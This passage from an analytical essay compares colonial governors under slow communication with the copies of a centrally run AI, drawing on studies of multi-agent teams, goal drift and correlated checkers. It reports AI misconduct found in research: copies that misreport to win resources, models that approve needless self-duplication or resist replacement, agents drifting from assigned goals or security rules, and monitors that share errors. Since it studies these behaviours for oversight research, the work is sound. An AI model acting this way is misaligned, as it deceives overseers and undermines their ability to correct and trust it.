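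On 16 December members of Parliament asked Hicks Beach, the minister responsible for Frere, whether Frere had issued an ultimatum to the Zulus, as Reuters had reported that morning. He replied that relations with the Zulus were threatening but, he hoped, not quite in the way the report suggested (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 December 1878 vol 243 cc858-9*). His latest telegram from Frere was nearly four weeks old, and he could not confirm the report. If the Reuters message traveled the same way as Frere's telegrams, it must have left the Cape before the Zulus received the ultimatum, and so could only have described what Frere planned to do.

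At eighteen days each way, news of the ultimatum would have reached London around 29 December, and an immediate order to stop would have reached the Cape around 16 January, five days after the invasion. With a cable, ministers would have had a month to forbid the invasion.

Hill puts more weight on what Frere reported. Following a 1994 history of the empire, he writes that Frere and a colleague, Theophilus Shepstone, falsified their reports to make a peaceful neighbor look like an imminent threat. Faster messages would have carried the same falsehoods, and Hill argues that speed alone could not have prevented the crisis. Frere defended himself by saying he had given ample warning. A member of Parliament quoted a passage (*HC Deb 27 February 1879 vol 243 cc1830-1*) in which Frere wrote that his information over the past year offered "little ground for any such hope of avoiding a war".

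Misleading reports probably helped bring Britain to the edge of war, but the last step looks more like the result of a delay that a disloyal agent exploited. Ministers opposed the war even on the information Frere had given them, so they could have refused it without knowing the truth about Cetshwayo if they had heard of the ultimatum in time. Frere might still have disobeyed a telegram, though Parkes had obeyed one three years earlier.

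### What cheap, rich links would leave unsolved

Some of the telegraph's limits, such as its price, would hardly affect an AI. By Nicholls's figures, a telegram from Japan to London cost 11 francs a word in 1875. At about 25 francs to the pound, a 600-word report would have cost about £260, more than an eighth of Alcock's 1860 salary of £2,000. Fletcher thinks price mattered less in Ceylon, where the treasury refunded the governor's telegrams, but even there officials usually kept to about twenty words.

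A twenty-word telegram could order an official to stop, but it left little room for explanation. Longer messages took more time as well as more money. In 1858 Ceylon's superintendent of telegraphs complained that his clerks had spent two hours signaling a 623-word news bulletin from the port of Galle to Colombo, about five words a minute. With the time needed to write and copy it, the bulletin came out only an hour before the coach brought the full letters and newspapers. An AI copy could send its entire working record in less time than those clerks took to send a sentence, and Gordon's excuse about the bank notes would no longer work.

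A more lasting difficulty is that the agent decides what to report. During the cholera epidemic, Ceylon's government used its telegrams to London more to argue that the island had too many immigrant laborers than to fight the disease. Fletcher connects this campaign with the government's wish for a new railway. Cheap communication helps if the center can collect the original records instead of asking for a summary. The center could also compare reports from several copies of the AI, as the Foreign Office compared Parkes's story with news from Berlin and St Petersburg. But each copy would still choose where to look and which questions to ask, and the center could not collect records of what nobody had examined.

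The telegraph also did not change what governors wanted. Hill tested one way it might have made them easier to discipline. If news travels faster, a governor caught misbehaving loses his post sooner, so a smaller premium over what he could earn elsewhere should deter him. Hill compared governors' salaries in each colony before and after the telegraph reached it, using data from 1864 to 1910. Pay was about £34 a year lower afterwards, but the standard error was £30, so the difference cannot be distinguished from zero.

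The theory may predict only a small change in pay. Suppose a governor expects to serve six more years at £1,000 a year above his next best job. If word of his misconduct and the order dismissing him together take half a year by mail, he loses £5,500, ignoring interest. By cable he loses nearly £6,000. Ministers could then cut the £1,000 premium by about £83 a year and keep the threat as strong as before, and a cut that size is just within Hill's margin of error. His result is therefore better evidence that the telegraph had no large effect on governors' pay than that it had none. Hill thinks the Colonial Office relied mainly on a different remedy, giving settlers a share in government so that people on the spot had reason to watch the governor.

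Copying is supposed to give agents the same aims as the center, which the telegraph could not do. The telegraph's history cannot test that claim, because Salisbury could not send a copy of himself to Tokyo, but it does show how much the argument for a centrally run AI depends on it. Fast links let the Foreign Office stop Parkes, who had announced his plan, but did not make Gordon disclose his. If some copies came to want something different from the center, good links would make them easier to check and stop, but would also carry their misleading reports and let them coordinate with each other.

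Even a loyal agent with good communications needs a superior who has time to answer. Satow wrote Salisbury 78 semi-official letters from Tokyo, besides his official reports and telegrams. Salisbury seldom replied, though his private secretary eventually assured Satow that the letters were "most interesting". Salisbury was also dealing with the Ottoman Empire, a possible war with France and the approach of the Boer War.

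## How much a central AI can know and decide at once

Lord Salisbury had no time to answer most of the letters Satow sent him from Tokyo. A centrally run AI could handle more letters by running more copies of itself, up to the number its chips could support. Its attention is therefore supposed to grow with its computing power. This looks correct for much ordinary work, but less so when one decision has to take account of everything the copies have found.

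### Separate tasks and joint decisions

An AI that runs a fleet of 10,000 ships can check their engine logs as 10,000 separate tasks. A thousand copies of the AI could finish almost a thousand times faster than one copy, because nothing in one ship's log changes how a copy should read another.

The ships' destinations have to be decided together. If a port can unload twenty ships a day, each extra arrival may delay the others. A thousand copies that each pick the best port for their own ten ships could easily fill one harbor and leave another empty, so some process has to compare all the claims on each port before the ships sail. For the copied executive in *What fully automated firms will look like*, reviewing code and answering customers can mostly be done separately, like the engine logs, while planning the products needs more coordination, like assigning ships to ports.

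Computer designers know a version of this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Let *s* be the share of a job that must happen in sequence, with each step waiting for the one before, and let *N* copies split the rest evenly. The job then goes faster than it would with one copy by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If 5% of a job must be done in sequence, ten copies of the AI are 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 16.8 times as fast, and 10,000 are just under twenty times as fast. If the job takes one copy 100 hours, five of those hours can't be divided among copies, so no number of copies can be more than twenty times as fast.

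The law can underestimate the gain from adding copies because it assumes a job of fixed size. An AI with more copies would often take on more work instead of doing the same work faster, and the part that must happen in sequence might then be a smaller share of the total. The law can also overestimate the gain because it leaves out the time coordination takes. Suppose the center needs 36 seconds to read each copy's results from the 100-hour job. Past about a hundred copies, each new one would then slow the job down. The whole job takes about seven hours with 100 copies, including one hour of reading, and about fifteen hours with 1,000 copies, including ten hours of reading.

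### A tree of reports

A central AI could have other copies do most of the reading, but their reports could still exceed what it can hold at once. Suppose 10,000 copies each send the center a report of 1,000 tokens every hour. A token is a piece of a word, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 English words. The center would receive 10 million tokens an hour. A lead agent that Anthropic described in 2025 could hold 200,000 tokens in its context, so one hour's reports would fill it fifty times.

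If 100 intermediate copies sit between the center and the rest, each can condense 100 reports into one digest of 1,000 tokens. The center then has to read only 100,000 tokens an hour, which fits. But each original report is cut from 1,000 tokens to an average of ten, or about seven words.

Some decisions are no worse when the center sees only summaries from intermediate copies. To find out how much fuel the fleet has left, each copy can add up a hundred figures and pass on the total, and the sum of those totals is exact. Summaries are also enough to find the ship with the least fuel.

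The loss is greater when two reports matter only in combination. One ship might have a broken pump while another, two days away, carries a spare it does not need. There are about 50 million possible pairs among 10,000 reports, and only about 1% of them fall within the same group of 100. For the other 99%, no copy reads both reports in full. The AI could regroup the reports and read them again, but it would need at least 101 different groupings for every pair to share a group, and about 10,000 intermediate copies to read them all within the hour. Spare computing power could be enough for this, but not for every combination of three reports, of which there are more than 160 billion.

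Weak signals can also get lost. Suppose a hundred ships report a strange vibration in the same make of engine, but each report goes to a different intermediate copy, which receives only one of them and may leave it out. If a hundred human clerks each had a one-in-ten chance of passing the report on, and judged independently, around ten mentions would reach the center. The chance that none did would be less than one in 30,000. Copies with the same weights and instructions may all judge alike. In the extreme case, they all pass the report on or all leave it out, so with the same one-in-ten chance, no mention would reach the center nine times out of ten.

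The intermediate copies therefore choose what the center knows, even if they are perfectly loyal. The center can tell them what to look for, but it has to write those instructions before it knows what the reports contain. It can also search the stored reports later to answer new questions, but somebody has to think of those questions first. If somebody asks about vibrating engines, a hundred copies could search the whole hour's reports at once, far more than Philip II's secretaries could have done with his archive.

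A large firm would need more layers of summaries. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical company that takes in trillions of tokens of data a day. If each layer cut the text to a hundredth of its length, three layers would reduce one trillion tokens to a million. A 1,000-token report's proportional share of the top summary would then be a thousandth of a token.

### Teams on a fixed budget

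*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a central coordinator helps, though with much smaller teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the central teams, one agent, the orchestrator, divided up the work, checked the results and combined them. In the third kind, agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined debate with an orchestrator. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

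The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team took over.

| Task | Single agent | Central team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

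Across all the teams and tasks, the average effect was −0.3%, but results varied enormously. The structure of the task seems to explain much of this variation. In the financial work, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then had only a few findings to combine. In the game, based on Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, laying out the stone and crafting it. A central team assigned the recipe to one agent, had a second check an inventory that everybody could already see, and left the only necessary step to a third.

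Centrally coordinated teams did better than independent ones on five of the six tasks, probably because an orchestrator checked the work. The orchestrator also made agents less likely to fail to use facts already established, which happened in 8.3% of cases under central coordination, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

Kim and colleagues estimate from the logs that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in central ones. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not wrong answers. On average, independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at about 53%, a much smaller gap.

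The study's most robust finding is that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones can do alone much of what those needed help with. As models improve, teams may become less useful on these tasks but may help with harder tasks that come within reach.

The quality of the center also mattered less than the quality of the workers. On the web research task, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, in all three companies' families of models. This was a single set of tasks, but it gives some reason to doubt that a brilliant center directing simpler parts is the best arrangement.

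These results are limited evidence about an AI with spare chips because the experiment fixed the total computing budget. Each extra agent left less computing for the others, so the experiment tested whether dividing a fixed amount of attention helps. It did not test the premise about attention, which concerns what happens when the total grows.

### Teams that could spend more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they find. On the company's internal test, this team did 90.2% better than a single agent running the same model as the lead agent. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which is easy to divide by company.

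Multi-agent systems such as this team used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. The team's gain over a single agent therefore shows that a system can read more by using more computing, as the premise about attention requires, but it is little evidence of whether the team used each token better.

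Running agents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. By Amdahl's law, a 90% cut means that at most a tenth of the original work had to happen in sequence. But in this design the lead agent waited for every subagent to finish before going on, so it could not redirect them while they worked, and one slow search could delay the whole system.

Subagents with no reason to work against the leader also wasted effort when its orders were vague. When the leader told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The leader had not told them enough about how to divide the job. Anthropic responded by having the leader give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on sources, and clear limits to its task. Writing these orders adds to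 the center's work, and more agents need more orders.

The company judged that these systems were not suited at the time to tasks in which every agent needs the same context or the agents depend closely on each other's work. It put most coding in that group. The judgment is a year and a half old, and agents have since become much better at long software projects, but it is consistent with the controlled experiment, where teams did best on work that was easy to divide.

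In earlier tests, six popular multi-agent systems from 2025 or before failed 41% to 87% of their respective tasks. Cemri and colleagues sorted such failures into fourteen kinds, which Kim and colleagues group under poor specification, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. The failure rates cannot be used to rank the systems because different systems faced different tests. They also do not show how much of the failure came from teamwork, because there was no single agent for comparison.

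Better models have made those failure rates out of date, but agents can still fail because of how they communicate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the failures in multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and finds that one failure can have several interacting causes. The study deliberately focused on failures, so it cannot show how often they happen. Its classification is meant to help detect failing discussions early, which might let a center step in before the wrong answer reaches it.

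### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team with a published record is far bigger than any in those experiments. In September 2026, a team of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid motion can break down and produce unlimited speeds. The proof passed a computer check.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the company organized the work. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message only each other. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. About 100 agents solved a related problem, in which the fluid has no friction, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to start from. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most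 useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the answer received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

People made at least some of the decisions that a center would make, including the choice to focus on one problem. Codex did roughly the job of the intermediate copies by selecting what one group would learn from another. But the outline doesn't describe a chain of command inside the winning group, so it is unclear whether some agents directed the others or they organized themselves as equals.

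The agents appear to have done a lot of thinking for each message they sent. They produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Over the 88 hours, the output averaged about 1.5 billion tokens an hour, roughly 150 times the flow in the reporting tree example. The effort succeeded even though no single copy could have read all of that output.

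The smaller experiments would have been a poor guide to how a group of 10,000 agents works. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that the number of turns a team took grew faster than the team's size, roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Extended to 10,000 agents, their formula gives about 21 million turns for a task that one agent finishes in seven. The formula was not meant for groups that large, and a group of 10,000 presumably works only if most of its members don't interact with each other most of the time.

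Mathematics is unusually well suited to this way of working. Thousands of agents can follow different ideas, and only one has to succeed. A proof can also be checked without reading all the failed attempts. In this case, a different model took another 17 hours to check the proof. The fleet's timetable has no such test. An agent might find a good plan for its own ships, but it couldn't tell whether the plan was good for the fleet without knowing what the other agents were planning.

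The agents also relied heavily on a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The pair had built breakdowns out of endless layers of well-behaved solutions, but the force needed to drive the fluid was too rough to meet the terms of the prize. This left the agents a difficult but fairly well-defined gap to fill. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, which is cheap for a famous theorem but too much to spend on most decisions.

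### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that the knowledge that matters in an economy is scattered among people who each know a little about particular circumstances of time and place, so a planning board could not run the economy well just by gathering enough data and calculating correctly. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. The shipper's knowledge becomes worthless within a week, and hardly any of it would appear in official statistics, because statisticians have to group together cases that differ in exactly the ways that matter to the person on the spot.

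Hayek thought prices conveyed dispersed knowledge better than a planner could. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing which mine closed, or even that one did. The price gives most of them all the information they need, and no official has to decide whom to tell.

This is mainly an argument about information. It would apply even if everybody were honest and wanted the same thing, so loyal copies don't answer it. A digest passed up the reporting tree would drop details like the shipper's knowledge that one hold is empty.

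An AI would have ways to pool knowledge that Hayek's planners lacked. Its copies could send the center their full records, share their internal representations, or merge what they had learned into one set of weights. Dai thought that spreading information among the copies of one AI would be a much smaller problem than conflicts between people with different values. That may be right, but the three methods are at very different stages of development.

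Anthropic's subagents can already save complete results as files and pass the lead agent only a reference, so the details don't get garbled on the way up. This removes one of the central planner's problems, since clerks no longer have to discard details when they report. But the center still has to know which file to open. A copy of the AI that needed cargo space could search every ship's records for an empty hold, but the center would have no reason to search unless someone had told it about the cargo.

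Researchers have had small numbers of language models share internal representations directly, but nobody is publicly known to have done it across an organization of thousands. Kim and colleagues list direct sharing among the approaches that might change their results, but they did not test it. It could save the time agents spend writing and reading messages, and it might preserve some meaning that words would lose. The center would still have to combine what arrived, and it would have more to take in if 10,000 copies each sent a richer message.

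Developers already do part of this merging when they train models. Many chips run copies of one model on different batches of text, and the software averages the resulting adjustments so that a single set of weights learns from all of them. *What fully automated firms will look like* cites Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. These methods are good at picking up patterns that recur across many examples. It would be much harder to build a center that could absorb everything its copies had learned on the job without losing older skills or confusing one post's facts with another's, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

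Merging also takes time. If the AI updated its weights every night, the center would learn that a ship had an empty hold this morning only after the ship had sailed. The copy on the spot is probably best placed to make decisions that depend on such knowledge.

The AI could also use prices, which were Hayek's own solution. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board set prices itself, raising them where there was a shortage and lowering them where there was a surplus. A center could allocate berths in a crowded port the same way, announcing a price for each day, letting every copy decide whether its ship's cargo was worth it, and adjusting the price until the number of ships matched the space. Copies that shared the center's goals would have no reason to misstate what a berth was worth to them, and the center would not need to read 10,000 cargo lists.

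Prices work less well for choices that cannot be made a little at a time. Digging a second harbor, for example, would change the value of every route at once. The center would need to forecast how the whole fleet would use it, and *What fully automated firms will look like* leaves open how an AI firm should make decisions on that scale. The firm might spend billions of dollars simulating different one-year plans, or it might give more money and computing power to whichever departments were doing well. In the second case, the departments would make many of the decisions, and the center would learn only afterwards which of them had been right.

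## How copies of one model come to differ

When a center leaves decisions to its departments, or sets a price for a berth and lets each copy respond, it relies on the copies sharing its goals. The reason to expect this is that they all have the same weights. But the weights only determine how a copy responds to its context, and no two copies at work have quite the same context.

### From the same weights to different conduct

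Suppose an operator loads one model on two machines and gives both copies identical instructions. A language model writes one token at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the two copies have a 99% chance of picking the same token at each step, the chance that their texts are still identical after 500 tokens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Most differences will be trivial, but what each copy writes next depends on what it has already written, so a small difference in an early plan can grow. An operator can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely token.

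The operator cannot give every copy the same instructions, because the copies have different jobs. If one is told to win customers and another is told to avoid losses, they will price the same goods differently. Each copy also builds up its own records, which can change its opinions as well as its knowledge. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after activities such as debate and reading. After ten rounds of debate with another company's model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9%. Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues after reading long texts from the opposing side, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

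Outsiders can produce such changes deliberately. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions on moral and safety questions and 43.3% of the actions it chose in related tasks. Models often disagree on these questions, and a copy might be harder to sway on firmer commitments. Even so, a rival might win over a copy with argument alone, without the inducement usually needed to win over a Spanish governor.

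Operators may also change a copy's weights. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on material for its post, or shrink it to run on a small machine such as a robot. One way to shrink a model is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), distillation can transfer some of a model's knowledge and tendencies, and a new model may use the old one's stored memories differently. The resulting models are not exact copies of the original, so they need separate tests.

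### Different information and different goals

Two copies can disagree without either being disloyal. Suppose one has read a report of mines in a strait and advises a ship to go around, while the other has not read it and advises sailing through. Both want the ship to arrive safely. If the first copy sends the report to the second, the disagreement should end. But a copy that had come to care more about punctuality than about the crew might still advise sailing through after reading it.

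One way to test whether copies differ in their goals or only in their information is to let them exchange everything they know and see whether they still disagree. The test is less reliable for language models than it sounds, because their goals can be stored in the same places as their information. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on assigning responsibility for what AI agents do, lists training, instructions and accumulated memories among the sources of an AI's objectives, and concludes that a cluster of copies may have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture. If two copies agree after exchanging their records, one may have learned a fact from the other, or it may have picked up the other's priorities.

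### When "my task" means two different tasks

Copies can be rivals even when their goals are worded identically, for example if each has the goal of making its own post look the most successful. Suppose copies A and B each have the goal "get my task to pass", and the center has one spare hour on a testing machine. The hour would raise A's chance of passing from 90% to 95% and B's from 40% to 80%.

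If both copies wanted as many tasks as possible to pass, they would agree to give B the hour, because that adds 0.4 expected passes and giving it to A adds only 0.05. But A wants its own task to pass, so it wants the hour for itself, and it could improve its chances by telling the center that its task is in trouble. Simply asking A for the truth, as Dai suggested, would not work here.

Philosophers call a goal agent-relative when what it requires depends on who holds it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought essay by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, considers whether AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years. It points out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. A designed AI need not have agent-relative goals, but training could easily produce them if it scores each run only on that run's own task.

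A model's goal about itself extends to other copies only if the model counts them as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked five models whether an identical deployment, with the same weights, context and objective, was "me". Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then fine-tuned versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to but expressed no preference or intention. They also asked whether the model would accept being shut down and replaced by the identical deployment.

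| What "I" refers to | Calls the identical deployment "me" | Accepts replacement by it |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% |
| The weights | 70% | 74% |
| The model family | 39% | 74% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% |
| This running process | 0% | 11% |

A center could presumably use such training to make copies give way to each other more readily, but the training had side effects. Models that identified with something copyable approved 42% to 53% of proposals to duplicate themselves for no practical benefit, compared with 15% before the training. When Hao and Ho asked the goal-trained versions to configure a more capable successor, the models made it a continuation of themselves 44% of the time. The original models did so 4% of the time and nearly always had the successor follow the operator. Training that makes copies more loyal to each other might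 therefore make them less obedient to the center. These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, so they are weak evidence of what the models would do with real power.

### One Claude managing another

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small business in which one AI agent managed another that ran on the same model, Claude. The managed agent, Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling things too cheaply. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, and Claudius had to report to it and get its approval for financial decisions.

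Cash's messages sounded strict. In one, Cash told Claudius to "Execute with discipline" and forbade profit margins below 50%. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But when Claudius asked permission to treat customers leniently, Cash refused more than a hundred requests and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic thought the shop might have begun making money despite Cash's management.

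The new role seems to have changed the form of the agents' generosity more than their inclination to be generous. Anthropic attributes many of the agents' problems to their training to be helpful, which it says led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Unlike Humphrey Marten, who kept marten skins for himself, neither agent kept anything, but the owner still lost money.

Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots" and linked this to their shared underlying model. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius was ready to go ahead, and Cash approved without adding any new knowledge. Another member of staff had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

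Outsiders could also confuse Claudius about who was in charge. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. When someone then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to reinstate Cash.

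Some changes worked better than adding a manager. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request, and considers this one of the most effective changes. A third agent, Clothius, designed custom merchandise and often sold it at a profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Project Vend was not a controlled experiment, because Anthropic upgraded the model, added tools and rewrote the instructions at the same time as customers grew tired of haggling. Nobody tried a manager built on a different model, so it is uncertain how much of Cash's leniency came from sharing Claudius's weights. Newer models might also run the shop better than the 2025 versions did.

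### Drift during long tasks

Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" until stricter instructions largely stopped them. This resembles persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the character its developer trained it to have. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research in which one older model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

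How far a copy drifts may depend on its job. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in three models' internal activations that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed within their normal range when helping with code or writing, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A copy that comforts people could therefore end up further from the original than one that maintains software. The user's latest message predicted a model's position along this direction much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn, which suggests that some of this drift might be easy to reverse.

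Goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the objective it was given, is closer to the problem of disloyal governors. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund, told either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions. Messages from clients and employees pressed them to do the opposite. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version, but every model drifted to some extent. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing a temporary goal that it should then have abandoned.

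The agents seem to have drifted mainly by imitating their own past behavior. When Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier rounds with a single repeated token, keeping the length the same, most of the drift disappeared. When they left the users' messages in place and replaced the agents' replies with nonsense, drift rose as the record grew longer. Many of the differences in these follow-up tests were too small to be statistically reliable, so imitation is only a likely explanation.

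*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds under pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and asked it to continue. Several models that had resisted the pressure followed the weaker agent's example. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the fund experiments, although most models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler.

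This complicates the plan to have copies pool what they know. Pooling corrects differences in information, but it may also spread a mistaken idea of the job, just as a new factor might learn from his predecessor's account books that everyone at the post keeps a few skins for themselves.

A long record can even prevent a loyal copy from following a new order. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 rounds and then rewrote the instructions to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although a version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at length before acting usually adopted it. A center that changes its policy would need to check that its copies are following the new one.

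Copies may also drift in the same direction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, a rule to follow throughout, and code comments with arguments for breaking it. One rule put speed ahead of repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini broke it in none of its runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task. It hardly ever drifted the other way, from security toward speed. The comments worked best when they appealed to values the models already held strongly. Those values presumably come from training, so copies of one model would share them.

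Grok Code Fast 1 was more erratic in the same test. One of its ten runs broke the rule at every step, and the other nine never did. The runs differed in task order and in the comments the model encountered, so random sampling may not have been the only cause.

All these models are at least about a year old, and the trend between the two fund experiments suggests that newer ones would resist better. But agents also work for much longer now, and a run of twelve coding tasks or 30 rounds of trading is short compared with a governor's term.

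### Checkers that make the same mistakes

If copies can go wrong, an obvious remedy is to have other copies check them. How well this works depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose that three checkers each err 5% of the time and that the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

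If they always err together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and the second and third checkers do not lower the error rate. As an intermediate example, suppose the checkers think alike on a random 30% of cases and judge independently on the rest.

| How the checkers err | Three checkers, majority wrong | Nine checkers, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| Alike in 30% of cases | 2.0% | 1.5% |
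| Always together | 5% | 5% |

Extra checkers soon stop helping when their errors are partly shared, because in 30% of cases they effectively give only one opinion. If their errors were independent, the center could make mistakes as rare as it liked by adding more checkers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

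For two checkers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from thinking alike. If each errs 5% of the time, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases when *ρ* is 0, about 2% when it is 0.36, and 5% when it is 1.

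Gorbett and colleagues, using one method of reading models' internals, found a correlation of 0.36 between different models of the same family. Two exact copies with the same context would presumably come closer to 1. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, but this hardly helped, because each model's accuracy mattered as much as the similarity between them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

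A center could not easily avoid shared mistakes by using another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make especially similar mistakes, but also that more accurate models make more similar mistakes in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same of more capable models. Giving checkers different evidence might help more than giving them different weights. If one copy reads the invoices while another counts the stock, a false invoice need not fool both.

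Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The center separately asks two checkers whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether 61 is smaller than 72. If both say yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both say that 61 is larger and not smaller, their answers are consistent and the error goes undetected.

### Ten thousand chances to go wrong

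Even a very reliable model will produce some bad copies if enough copies are running. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deviating seriously from its goal in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that none deviates that month is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and the center should expect ten deviations a month. If its checks have a 99% chance of catching each deviation, the chance that at least one goes undetected is still almost 10% a month.

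If the copies were so alike that they all deviated together or not at all, an average of ten would still deviate each month. But none would deviate in 999 months out of 1,000, and in the other month the center would lose every copy at once. An empire can deal with ten corrupt governors much more easily than with a revolt by all its governors. Some difference between copies is therefore useful to the center, as long as the loyal copies can contain the others and misconduct does not spread.

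### Keeping copies loyal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest reply to these worries. They accept that an AI's goals might shift as it learns, since its values may not be neatly separate from the rest of its thinking, and that the concepts it uses to understand a goal may change in meaning. They propose that an institution manage this risk through how it organizes the AI's copies.

The institution would often reset copies to a well-tested saved state, as Shulman proposed for emulations. When an important or unfamiliar question arose, it would start several fresh copies, give each the same facts in a different order, and compare their answers. If the answer depended on the order, the institution would know that something irrelevant was influencing the decision.

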